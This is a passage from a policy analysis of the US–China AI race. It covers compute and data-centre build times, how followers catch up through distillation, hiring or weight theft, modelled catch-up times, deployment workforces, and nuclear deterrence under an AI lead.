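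Processors seem to be less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of those in the baseline scenario.

*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because Chinese buyers want more than it can supply. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a single site, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push*. That is half of the roughly 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

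The shortage could also delay the government's plans. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a national network that would run on 80 per cent Chinese chips and might be ready in 2028. At Horinger's cost per unit of compute, $295 billion would buy the equivalent of about 3.7 million H100s. Chinese chips would have to supply about 3 million of these, three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Newer chips should be cheaper for the same compute, so the same budget would buy more compute and raise the number needed.

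China could therefore use additional chips quickly if it could get them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that American exports of three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Looser American export controls could thus save China years of factory building, but a leader has little reason to loosen them during a contest.

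### Capacity already under construction

A data centre that a follower orders after the leader's advance will usually open too late, but one it started two years earlier may open when it is needed.

Suppose a leader automates its AI research on 1 January 2027, and its rivals have a year to respond. A follower needs one month to notice and two to decide, so it places its orders on 1 April. The table shows when each order would be ready under the estimates above.

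| Order placed on 1 April 2027 | Time needed | Ready | Before 1 January 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips for a building that already has power | About 6 months for delivery, plus up to 5 for installation | October 2027 to March 2028 | Possibly |
| Gigawatt data centre at the pace of Colossus 2 | 13–18 months | May to October 2028 | No |
| Gigawatt data centre that takes two years | 24 months | April 2029 | No |
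| Large power plant | 2–3 years | April 2029 to April 2030 | No |
| Expansion of a chip factory | About 2 years | April 2029 | No |
| New advanced chip factory | 4–5 years | April 2031 to April 2032 | No |

If the follower began a gigawatt data centre in October 2025 and took two years to build it, the centre would open in October 2027, three months before the window closes. Large sites also open in stages, so part of one could be working within the window even if the rest was not. Stargate's site in Shackelford County, Texas, should reach its full two gigawatts at the end of 2028, but its developer planned to hand over the first building in late 2026.

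Projects already under way may still do little to help the follower catch up, because it would have finished them whatever the leader did, and the leader has projects of its own. The seven Stargate sites alone should have more than nine gigawatts of capacity by 2029. That is enough to power the equivalent of 20 million H100s, or as much AI compute as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

A follower can improve its position by taking over other companies' unfinished projects. OpenAI had planned to expand its Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has since partnered with the developer on an adjacent 900-megawatt site. In an emergency, a rich company could offer to buy a half-finished data centre, and a government could assign one to a national project.

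A follower could also prepare by building data centres with power and cooling but no chips. Epoch AI estimates that everything except the computing hardware accounts for $14 billion of the $44 billion cost per gigawatt, so an empty site would cost about a third as much as a full one. The follower would save at least a year of construction. It would still need a supplier able to deliver a gigawatt's worth of chips at short notice, which is far more than the tens of thousands in the table, and China's own chipmakers could not do that today.

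### Growing faster than the leader

New capacity narrows the ratio between leader and follower only if the follower's compute grows faster than the leader's. Suppose the leader starts with nine units of compute and the follower with one, roughly the current American lead over China. If both double their compute every 12 months, the ratio stays at 9 to 1.

Suppose the follower doubles every eight months while the leader still doubles every 12. After two years the leader has 36 units and the follower eight, so the ratio has fallen to 4.5 to 1, but the gap has grown from eight units to 28. At these rates, the ratio halves every two years and the follower catches up after more than six years.

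Epoch AI's projections for chip production imply similar growth rates. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's output would fall from about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 to 100 times in 2028. At that pace, Huawei would need another 13 years to match Nvidia. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output would grow much faster and reach the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Nvidia would still produce about seven times as much if its output stayed at the 2028 level.

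The leader's growth might slow first. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to lead times. A company spending $30 million can rent chips almost immediately, one spending $3 billion may need a new data centre, and one spending $300 billion may need new chip factories. Investors prefer to see the returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, so longer projects also delay the next investment decision. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute by about 2030. After accounting for longer lead times, Epoch AI put the date at about 2035.

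This would help a smaller follower that can buy from the same suppliers. If it has a tenth of the leader's compute, its next expansion might take a year less. China would benefit much less, because export controls force it to develop its own chip industry even for an expansion small enough that an American company could order the chips. A government worried about a rival might also pay for several expansions at once without waiting for returns, though the physical work would still take time.

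Recent construction raises doubts about the size of the effect. SynMax's *Data center construction trends 2025-2027* reports that the median data centre in 2025 came online about five months sooner than before, and that large campuses are no longer more likely to be delayed than medium-sized ones. SynMax sells data on construction, and its analysis covers data centres rather than chip factories. But Colossus 2 also took less time than the two to three years Epoch AI had estimated for very large projects. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power in a single data centre has kept doubling every ten months. The record for compute has grown faster, partly because chips have become more efficient.

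### Whether AI could shorten the delays

AI could speed up the planning first, since it could design buildings, prepare permit applications, find suppliers and coordinate contractors without robots. Suppose this work takes six months of a two-year project, and construction and deliveries take the other 18 months. Even if AI did the planning instantly, the project would still take 18 months. To finish in a year, AI would also have to cut the time for construction and deliveries by a third.

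Some of that physical time is avoidable. Human managers finished Colossus 1 in 122 days when others expected two years, so better organisation might bring ordinary projects closer to the fastest ones. But builders would need more workers and equipment to work this quickly at many sites at once. Abilene alone had about 3,000 construction workers in July 2025.

Robots could replace some of the workers, but someone has to manufacture them first, in factories that may also need expanding. Epoch AI considers large reductions from robotics or AI-designed projects very speculative. If a takeoff lasted less than a year, robots would probably arrive too late to help a follower build its first new data centres. If it lasted several years, they could shorten every later delay.

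AI might shorten the time between installing equipment in a chip factory and reaching full production by finding the causes of faulty chips sooner. It might also help China design its own lithography machines, which is partly a research problem. The forecast that the machines will arrive after 2030 could then be too pessimistic, although engineers would still have to build and test each version.

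The leader would probably benefit first, since it would have the best AI and the most compute to run it on. It could keep that AI for its own projects and use the extra income from faster construction to pay for further construction, which is the reinvestment effect in Sytsma's model. If it sold the AI to construction companies and equipment makers, its rivals would gain too. A follower with a larger manufacturing industry might eventually gain more, because it would have more factories and workers for the AI to direct, but only if it had good enough AI before the leader expanded its own industry.

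Software for Chinese chips is one area where the follower could gain more than the leader from the start. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes this software as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. AI systems that write code could work on these problems without waiting for new factories. Nvidia's customers would gain less from similar work because their software already functions well. Better software would let China get more out of the chips it has, though it would not supply the missing memory.

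## Catching up by copying the leader

A follower that cannot get enough chips in time can still benefit from the leader's research. If it knows which of the leader's experiments worked, it can skip many of the ones that failed.

### The routes and how fast they work

Rivals can learn most easily from public information. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, with limited information about how it worked. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

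Rivals also benefit from learning that something is possible, because it shows them where to put their effort. A leader that stops publishing its methods still reveals what is possible whenever it shows what its models can do.

Copying a method takes time even when the method is public. Epoch AI points out that a follower might need a three-month training run to use a new method, even if it understood the method on the day of release. The leader would keep advancing during those months. The follower also has to run its own experiments to work out which details matter.

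A follower that hires the leader's staff gains unpublished knowledge, including which ideas failed. But the leader can usually offer them more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Dan Wang notes in Freedom Frequency that access to more compute also attracts them. A leader can limit what departing staff take with them by sharing its most valuable secrets with fewer people. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people might know those secrets anyway.

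Theft could be the fastest route. A follower that steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can skip the training run and use the model as soon as it has loaded the weights onto enough suitable chips. Stolen training code and research notes take longer to use, but they also help the follower build the next model. Better security would close this route, though, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, AI companies cannot yet keep out a well-resourced state.

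The last route is distillation, in which the follower sends the leader's model a large number of questions and tasks, then trains its own model on the answers. This needs surprisingly little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

How closely a distilled model matches the original depends on its size and the skill tested. R1 scored 97.3 per cent on a mathematics test and 71.5 per cent on difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, scored 94.3 and 62.1 per cent. One with 1.5 billion scored 83.9 per cent in mathematics but only 33.8 per cent in science. Distillation cannot fully replace reinforcement learning.

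Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective, but not ten times. If it tripled the value of each chip, a ninefold disadvantage in compute would shrink to threefold. Public methods and hiring help less, because the leader can also copy and recruit from its rivals. For example, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American companies are building products on Chinese open models.

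The delays below are rough estimates.

| Route | Likely delay | What would shut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Public methods and results | 3–7 months or more | Publishing less, though demonstrations still show what is possible |
| Hiring | Months | Higher pay at the leader, and fewer staff who know its secrets |
| Stolen weights | Days to weeks after the theft | Better security |
| Training on outputs | 3–6 months after a model's release | Keeping the best models internal, hiding their reasoning, choosing customers carefully |

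### How far behind Chinese models are

Most recent measurements put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. Wang wrote in November 2026 that the leading American laboratories were six to nine months ahead. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, finds that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public. Across CAISI's tests, the model performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

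DeepSeek V4 scored within about six percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the mathematics and science tests. But it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 per cent on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, and 46 per cent to 79 per cent on a largely private test of abstract reasoning. Developers can prepare for public tests, sometimes without meaning to, so private ones are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

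Britain's AI Security Institute measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and finds that it has stayed roughly the same since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October, matched an Anthropic model from June on three new tests.

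| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, on many tests | 7 months on average; 4–14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Wang in Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Leading laboratories in each country | 6–9 months |

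Some leaderboards show almost no gap between American and Chinese models. Stanford found near parity on one of them in April 2026. In July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the text ranking of Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. OpenAI had released its model only a week earlier.

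Votes of this kind make models look more alike than they are, because many everyday questions are too easy to reveal the differences. Epoch AI notes that voters preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although the smaller model does considerably worse on some tests. Two models can therefore tie in a popularity ranking even if one is several months behind on harder work. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that, in the same month as the tie, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on a test of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

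Changing the test can also change the ranking. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis then added harder reasoning, real software engineering and more private questions to the index. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), an article on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to twelfth on the new version. It scored 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

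All these lags are between models that outsiders can test. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is larger.

### The dispute over training on American outputs

American companies and officials say distillation explains much of China's progress. By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Kimi K3's release in July made the argument more urgent. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) says the release packed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

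AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which found that Chinese organisations were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. This is good evidence that the practice is common, but it does not establish how much worse Chinese models would be without it. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

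The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains Kimi K3's poor results in hacking. A model trained on another's answers learns mostly what those answers cover, and American companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks, so the answers would probably include little about hacking. But Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on hacking, and K3.1 Pro's improvement three months later suggests that the weakness was not hard to fix.

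In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Joachim Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capabilities from those that depend on the United States, such as those gained through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They focus particularly on distillation because it may contribute a lot and looks easier to stop than some of the other sources. If much of China's progress depends on copying, catching up with a leader that had stopped would be harder than China's present lag suggests.

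### How long it takes to catch up with a leader that stops

The economist Li Gan gives this idea a mathematical form in *Agreements Have a Clock*. On top of its own research, the follower in Gan's model closes a fixed share of the remaining capability gap each month by copying. In a simplified version, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed. Let G be the capability gap, a the follower's monthly progress from its own research and d the monthly share of the gap that it closes by copying. Once the leader stops, the gap changes as follows:

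**change in G per month = −(a + d·G)**

The amount G + a/d then shrinks at the rate d. If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, after t months it satisfies:

**G(t) + a/d = (G₀ + a/d)·e^(−d·t)**

The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero, at time T. Rearranging gives e^(d·T) = 1 + d·G₀/a. The last term, d·G₀/a, is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops. Calling it u gives the catch-up formula:

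**T = ln(1 + u) ÷ d**

Suppose the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped. Its speed was a + d·G₀, so its lag in months was G₀ ÷ (a + d·G₀), which equals u ÷ (d·(1 + u)). If the lag was six months and catching up takes twelve, u must be about 3.9 and d about 0.133. Copying then supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress, or 3.9 parts for every part from its own research.

The table follows this example month by month.

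| Months since the leader stopped | Share of the gap left | Follower's speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% |

The follower closes half the gap in less than four months and needs another eight to close the rest. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy, and by the end it depends entirely on its own research. If copying had stopped on the first day, the follower would have needed about 29 months to close the gap through its own research.

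These figures are illustrative, because Gan calculated the importance of copying (80 per cent) from the AI Futures Project's judgments of the lag and the catch-up time rather than measuring it. If the catch-up time were still twelve months, the share would be 94 per cent with a lag of four months and 58 per cent with a lag of eight.

In Gan's full model, the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute and better AI. Copying closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and initially supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. With those numbers, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of about 16 months, and the acceleration shortens it to 12. Halving the rate of copying raises the full model's catch-up time to 14.9 months. The same equations give about 20 months with no copying.

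If the leader stopped, a follower six months behind with the same amount of compute would catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. This would take less than six months because compute keeps growing, so the follower would have more of it than the leader had when it made the same progress. If both kept going with equal compute, the follower would stay six months behind.

In Gan's main example, the follower does its own research only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. Parrack estimates that China has about a ninth of American compute, or 11 per cent. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country with a ninth of the compute that used it equally well would do research a third as fast. If the leader stopped, that country could close a six-month lag in about eleven months without copying. To keep pace with a leader that had not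 stopped, it would need copying for only about half its progress, and its catch-up time would be eight or nine months. China may therefore depend less on copying than Gan's twelve-month example implies, unless its laboratories get much less out of each chip.

### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

These catch-up times don't measure how a follower would fare against a leader that keeps advancing. To estimate that, Gan uses a capability index that starts at 0 when the leader has an Automated Coder and reaches 1 when it has Top-Expert-Dominating AI. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, a figure that also comes from the AI Futures Project.

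Progress accelerates in two ways. Compute doubles every six months, which doubles the leader's research capacity every year because of the square root. Better AI also makes research more productive, by a factor of ten between the start and the end. With Gan's values, the leader's position on the index after t months is approximately:

**F(t) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.492·(2^(t/12) − 1)]**

The table applies this curve to a leader and to a follower exactly six months behind. The follower's first value is negative because the follower does not yet have an Automated Coder.

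| Month | Leader | Follower six months behind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | −0.058 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.099 |
| 12 | 0.294 | 0.099 | 0.195 |
| 15 | 0.493 | 0.178 | 0.315 |
| 18 | 1.000 | 0.294 | 0.706 |

The leader reaches the halfway point after about 15 months and covers the other half in the last three months. When it finishes, the follower has covered 0.29 of the index. The time lag has not changed, but the gap on the index is twelve times as large as at the start.

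The size of the gap depends on how Gan chose to number the index, so research productivity may be a better measure of it. With the same compute, the leader's AI initially makes research about 1.1 times as productive as the follower's AI does. By month 18, the ratio is about five.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a lag of six to nine months means that the leader's models can handle tasks about three to five times as long as those a follower's models can handle. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean tasks 8 to 23 times as long.

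In Gan's model the follower does slightly better than a constant lag, because a wider gap gives it more to copy. Solving the equations for the follower as well puts it at about 0.35 after 18 months, roughly five months behind. This assumes that the follower can still absorb a tenth of the gap every month when the leader's AI is far beyond its own, and that the leader's discoveries keep leaking out.

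### Whether copying would survive a takeoff

A leader that uses AI to improve AI can still lose its lead. Suppose its first model builds a second, and the second builds a third. A follower that gets hold of the third model can use it to build a fourth without paying for the research behind the first two. If it finishes before the leader, it takes the lead at a fraction of the cost. By this argument, self-improvement could even help followers, since each new model would contain more of the skill needed to build the next one.

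The argument works only if the follower can get the leader's latest model, or use it freely enough to do research. The leader can prevent this by running its best models only on its own chips. It can sell weaker or narrower models, or products that its AI has designed, and limit how much any customer uses. OpenAI already hides its models' full reasoning, which makes their outputs less useful for training other models. Qi thinks American companies are trying to reduce the spread of their capabilities, which would force followers to rely more on their own compute, data and training methods.

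These measures reduce sales, and in a competitive market another company may release something almost as good. One careless competitor could let everyone keep distilling. But in a fast takeoff the leader might lose sales for only a few months, and it might expect its research to be worth much more than those sales.

Copying may be too slow even without such measures. If a follower needs three months to train on the leader's outputs, a perfect copy of the leader's model from month 15 of Gan's takeoff is ready in month 18, when the follower is at 0.49 on the index and the leader is at 1. Followers' own AI could speed up the work of copying, as Davidson argued, but it would not necessarily shorten a training run on a small stock of chips.

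Theft avoids the training run, so it is the copying method most likely to remain viable. But stealing a model does not give the follower the leader's chips. Suppose a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute steals its model in month 12 and copies nothing afterwards. The theft brings the follower level with the leader, but its research moves only a third as fast at the same level of capability. By Gan's equations, it reaches about 0.43 in month 18, when the leader finishes. If it steals the model in month 15 instead, it reaches about 0.61. With equal compute, either theft would let it finish at the same time as the leader.

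The case that self-improvement locks in a lead is therefore strongest when the leader has both good security and far more compute than anyone else. Epoch AI points out that such a leader, with more chips for its automated researchers, could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. A rival American company with as many chips as the leader could make much better use of a leak than China could, and its employees may already know many of the same people and methods. A follower with few chips would have to steal repeatedly, and each successful theft would give the leader another chance to discover how it was done.

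## Putting AI to use, and how much a rival needs to act as a check

A follower that has caught up with the leader's model restrains the leader only once it runs its own model at scale on inference compute and puts it to useful work in cyber defence, industry or the armed forces.

### Delays between having a model and using it

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security experts for the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*. The experts often described adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

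American experience supports him. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to speed up military AI. Almost three months later, Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, still found that dysfunctional procurement and shortages of computing for classified work were delaying or preventing AI adoption. Pay caps and slow hiring also kept AI specialists out of government.

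Companies have also had delays. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Chan (2026) reports in his testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that the Chinese carmakers Xiaomi and NIO were still only experimenting with humanoid robots on their assembly lines in April 2026.

Strategic weapons take longest. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade.

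Pruet and colleagues propose that governments track "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a decision to use a country's computing for national purposes and when that capacity is online. This covers only part of mobilization time, since an army or a power company still has to learn to use the AI afterwards.

### How many AI workers a stock of chips can run

A country's inference compute limits how many copies of a model it can run at once, and so how large its AI workforce can be.

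Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, and that in one day these chips could produce several times the text of all the books ever written. Suppose "several" means three and there are 130 million books of about 100,000 tokens each. The chips would then produce about 450 million tokens a second. If one AI worker uses 20 tokens a second, the chips could run 22.5 million workers. Running around the clock, these would work as many hours as about 95 million people with 40-hour weeks.

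A country with a ninth of the compute could run 2.5 million of the same workers. The figure of 20 tokens is a guess, and doubling it would halve both workforces, but the ratio would still be 9 to 1. When the models are equally good:

**workforce ratio = compute ratio × ratio of the shares of compute used to run workers**

A leader that uses most of its chips for research has fewer left to run AI workers. The 19 per cent in the table is the share of chips that serves customers in Larsen and Dean's illustrative company.

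| Share of chips running AI workers | Leader's workers | Follower's workers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use all their chips | 22.5 million | 2.5 million | 9 to 1 |
| Leader 19%, follower 50% | 4.3 million | 1.25 million | 3.4 to 1 |
| Leader 19%, follower 100% | 4.3 million | 2.5 million | 1.7 to 1 |

A follower could therefore nearly match the leader in deployed AI while the leader concentrated on research. But the follower would have to give up its own research to do so, and the leader could move its chips back to deployment. The United States as a whole is also unlikely to use its chips the way one frontier company does, because most of them are outside the leading laboratories.

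A better model changes the comparison, especially for long jobs. Suppose a single mistake ruins a job, and the leader's model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the follower's 98 per cent. The last column assumes the leader also has nine times as many workers.

| Steps in the job | Leader's success rate | Follower's success rate | Jobs the leader finishes for each one the follower finishes |
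|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 10 |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 25 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% | About 1,400 |

Workers that check and correct their own mistakes would narrow these gaps. The better model may also need more computing. If it needs five times as much per step, the leader finishes only twice as many ten-step jobs as the follower, and would do better to use a model that needs less computing for them. The leader still finishes almost 300 times as many of the longest jobs.

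Extra copies may not make up for a weaker model at all. Pruet and colleagues describe plans that look attractive unless a side can see enough moves ahead to recognize them as traps. A side that can see that far can set such traps for one that can't.

### Whether China has a head start in use

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting that the best models will bring a strategic advantage, and China as betting on cheap, "good enough" models that spread quickly through its economy and abroad.

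Chan finds that Chinese policymakers are more interested in using AI in factories, hospitals and government services than in building AGI. The robot maker Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, and robotics is a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that RAND compared 1,181 AI developers and found that Chinese firms work more in robotics, manufacturing, transport and energy, while American firms work more in software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity.

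Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that a three-month gap between models can disappear if the side that is behind uses AI better in its operations. The Modern War Institute at West Point similarly argues that ideas now spread within months, so the advantage goes to whoever has the resources to build on them and field the results fastest. But compute is one of those resources, and China has much less of it.

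The RAND survey counts firms, so it does not measure how much AI they run. 5,000 robots are a small workforce, less than twice the number of people building OpenAI's Abilene data centre in mid-2025. China's experience with robots and factories would help it most if the contest lasted long enough for the robot industry to grow.

Chinese developers have also reduced the computing their models need. If a Chinese model needed a quarter of the computing for the same job, the American advantage in workers would be about 2 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. But American companies can download many of these models too, and Airbnb's customer service agent already relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. If both countries ran the same efficient model, the ratio would return to 9 to 1.

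China's emphasis on deployment therefore does not remove its shortage of inference compute. That emphasis matters more for small models that run inside cars and robots than for millions of AI workers doing research or defending networks. American firms are also strongest in software and cybersecurity, where a new model can be useful within days.

### What a check requires

How much a follower has to mobilize depends on whether it is trying to match the leader, defend itself well enough to survive, or make an attack on it unacceptably harmful to the attacker. The times below are rough estimates.

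| Standard | What the follower needs | Likely mobilization time |
|---|---|---|
| Match the leader | Comparable models, chips, factories and weapons | Months to two years for a large company with access to the same suppliers; possibly more than a decade for China |
| Survive | A model not far behind, chips to run it, and people to install its fixes | Months for software; years for buildings and equipment |
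| Impose unacceptable costs | Nuclear forces that can survive an attack, control of vital supplies, or the means to disable data centres | Days to months if it already has them |

A follower can survive without matching the leader, but the leader's larger workforce still matters. In the example above, a leader that used a tenth of its AI workers for cyberattacks would have 2.25 million attackers, almost as many as the follower's whole AI workforce. A defender does not need one worker per attacker, since it has its own source code and only has to fix each flaw once. But it has to protect everything important, while the attackers can concentrate on a few targets. Parrack points out that the United States could put several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker, which China could not do in return.

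Inflicting unacceptable damage requires the least new AI. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can put only limited pressure on Russia because of its nuclear weapons. In such a contest, he said, willingness to run risks matters more than the balance of power.

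This option is mostly available to states. A company that falls behind a domestic rival cannot lawfully sabotage it, so it has to catch up, protect itself or persuade the government to act.

### Nuclear forces under an AI lead

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An AI leader could remove that ability by destroying all its rival's weapons at once, disabling the networks that command them, or building missile defences that stop any that survive.

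*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large the prize must be to make a first strike worthwhile:

**V\* = (I + (1 − π)·D) ÷ π**

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is a fixed cost. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 10 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is at least 910. At 90 per cent, a prize of about 12 is enough. The paper argues that the race to AGI differs from a nuclear standoff because the loser has no second strike. That follows from its assumption that a leader with AGI it can control dominates every domain. But a rival's missiles and submarines remain dangerous until the leader finds a way to stop them.

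Submarines are especially hard to stop. Winter-Levy writes that seawater blocks radar almost completely, that the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and that a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. If an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 12 submarines, it would destroy all 12 only 54 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, at least one submarine would still survive about one time in nine. A breakthrough in sensors could make the chances less independent, since a method that found one submarine would probably find the rest.

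Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the high cost of countering nuclear weapons has protected deterrence more than physical limits have. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, the attacker can always afford more missiles than the defender can stop. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then build satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

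Pimpale's figures leave the size of the saving in doubt. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile, and his example of a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold cut. Research and administration account for 49 to 69 per cent of spending at the two space companies he examines, so eliminating those costs would cut the total by a factor of two to three. The rest would have to come from production and components, where he also expects large savings because much of the price covers design and testing.

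*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Submarines can use decoys, for instance, and a state can jam its rival's sensors. Pimpale replies that a follower with weaker AI might pay more for each new silo than the leader pays to defeat it. Followers' countermeasures can also be slow to deploy. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and the last of the 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have been deployed.

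But the leader's projects would take years too. The first American satellite of the kind Pimpale describes is due to launch in 2028, and a rival would see a large constellation going up. So nuclear forces probably give a follower years to respond, even if the software takeoff lasts only months. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy, cautioned that a fast takeoff could change this. She also doubted that a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

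Nuclear threats are credible mainly when a state's territory or government is at stake. They probably would not stop a leader from taking over world markets or claiming most of the energy available in space. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a state that fears losing its deterrent, even without good reason, could be quick to use nuclear weapons in a crisis.

### Control of supply chains

A follower may also control something the leader needs. JPMorganChase notes that China controls critical parts of the hardware supply chain. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

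A blockade would quickly slow a leader that depended on new chips, but it would do little against a software intelligence explosion, which doesn't need them. AI could also help the leader find substitutes for goods the blockade cut off. Pruet and colleagues describe current work on using AI to find replacements for rare earth elements, and note that Germany's invention of the Haber-Bosch process reduced its need to import saltpetre for explosives.

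### The threat to disable a rival's AI project

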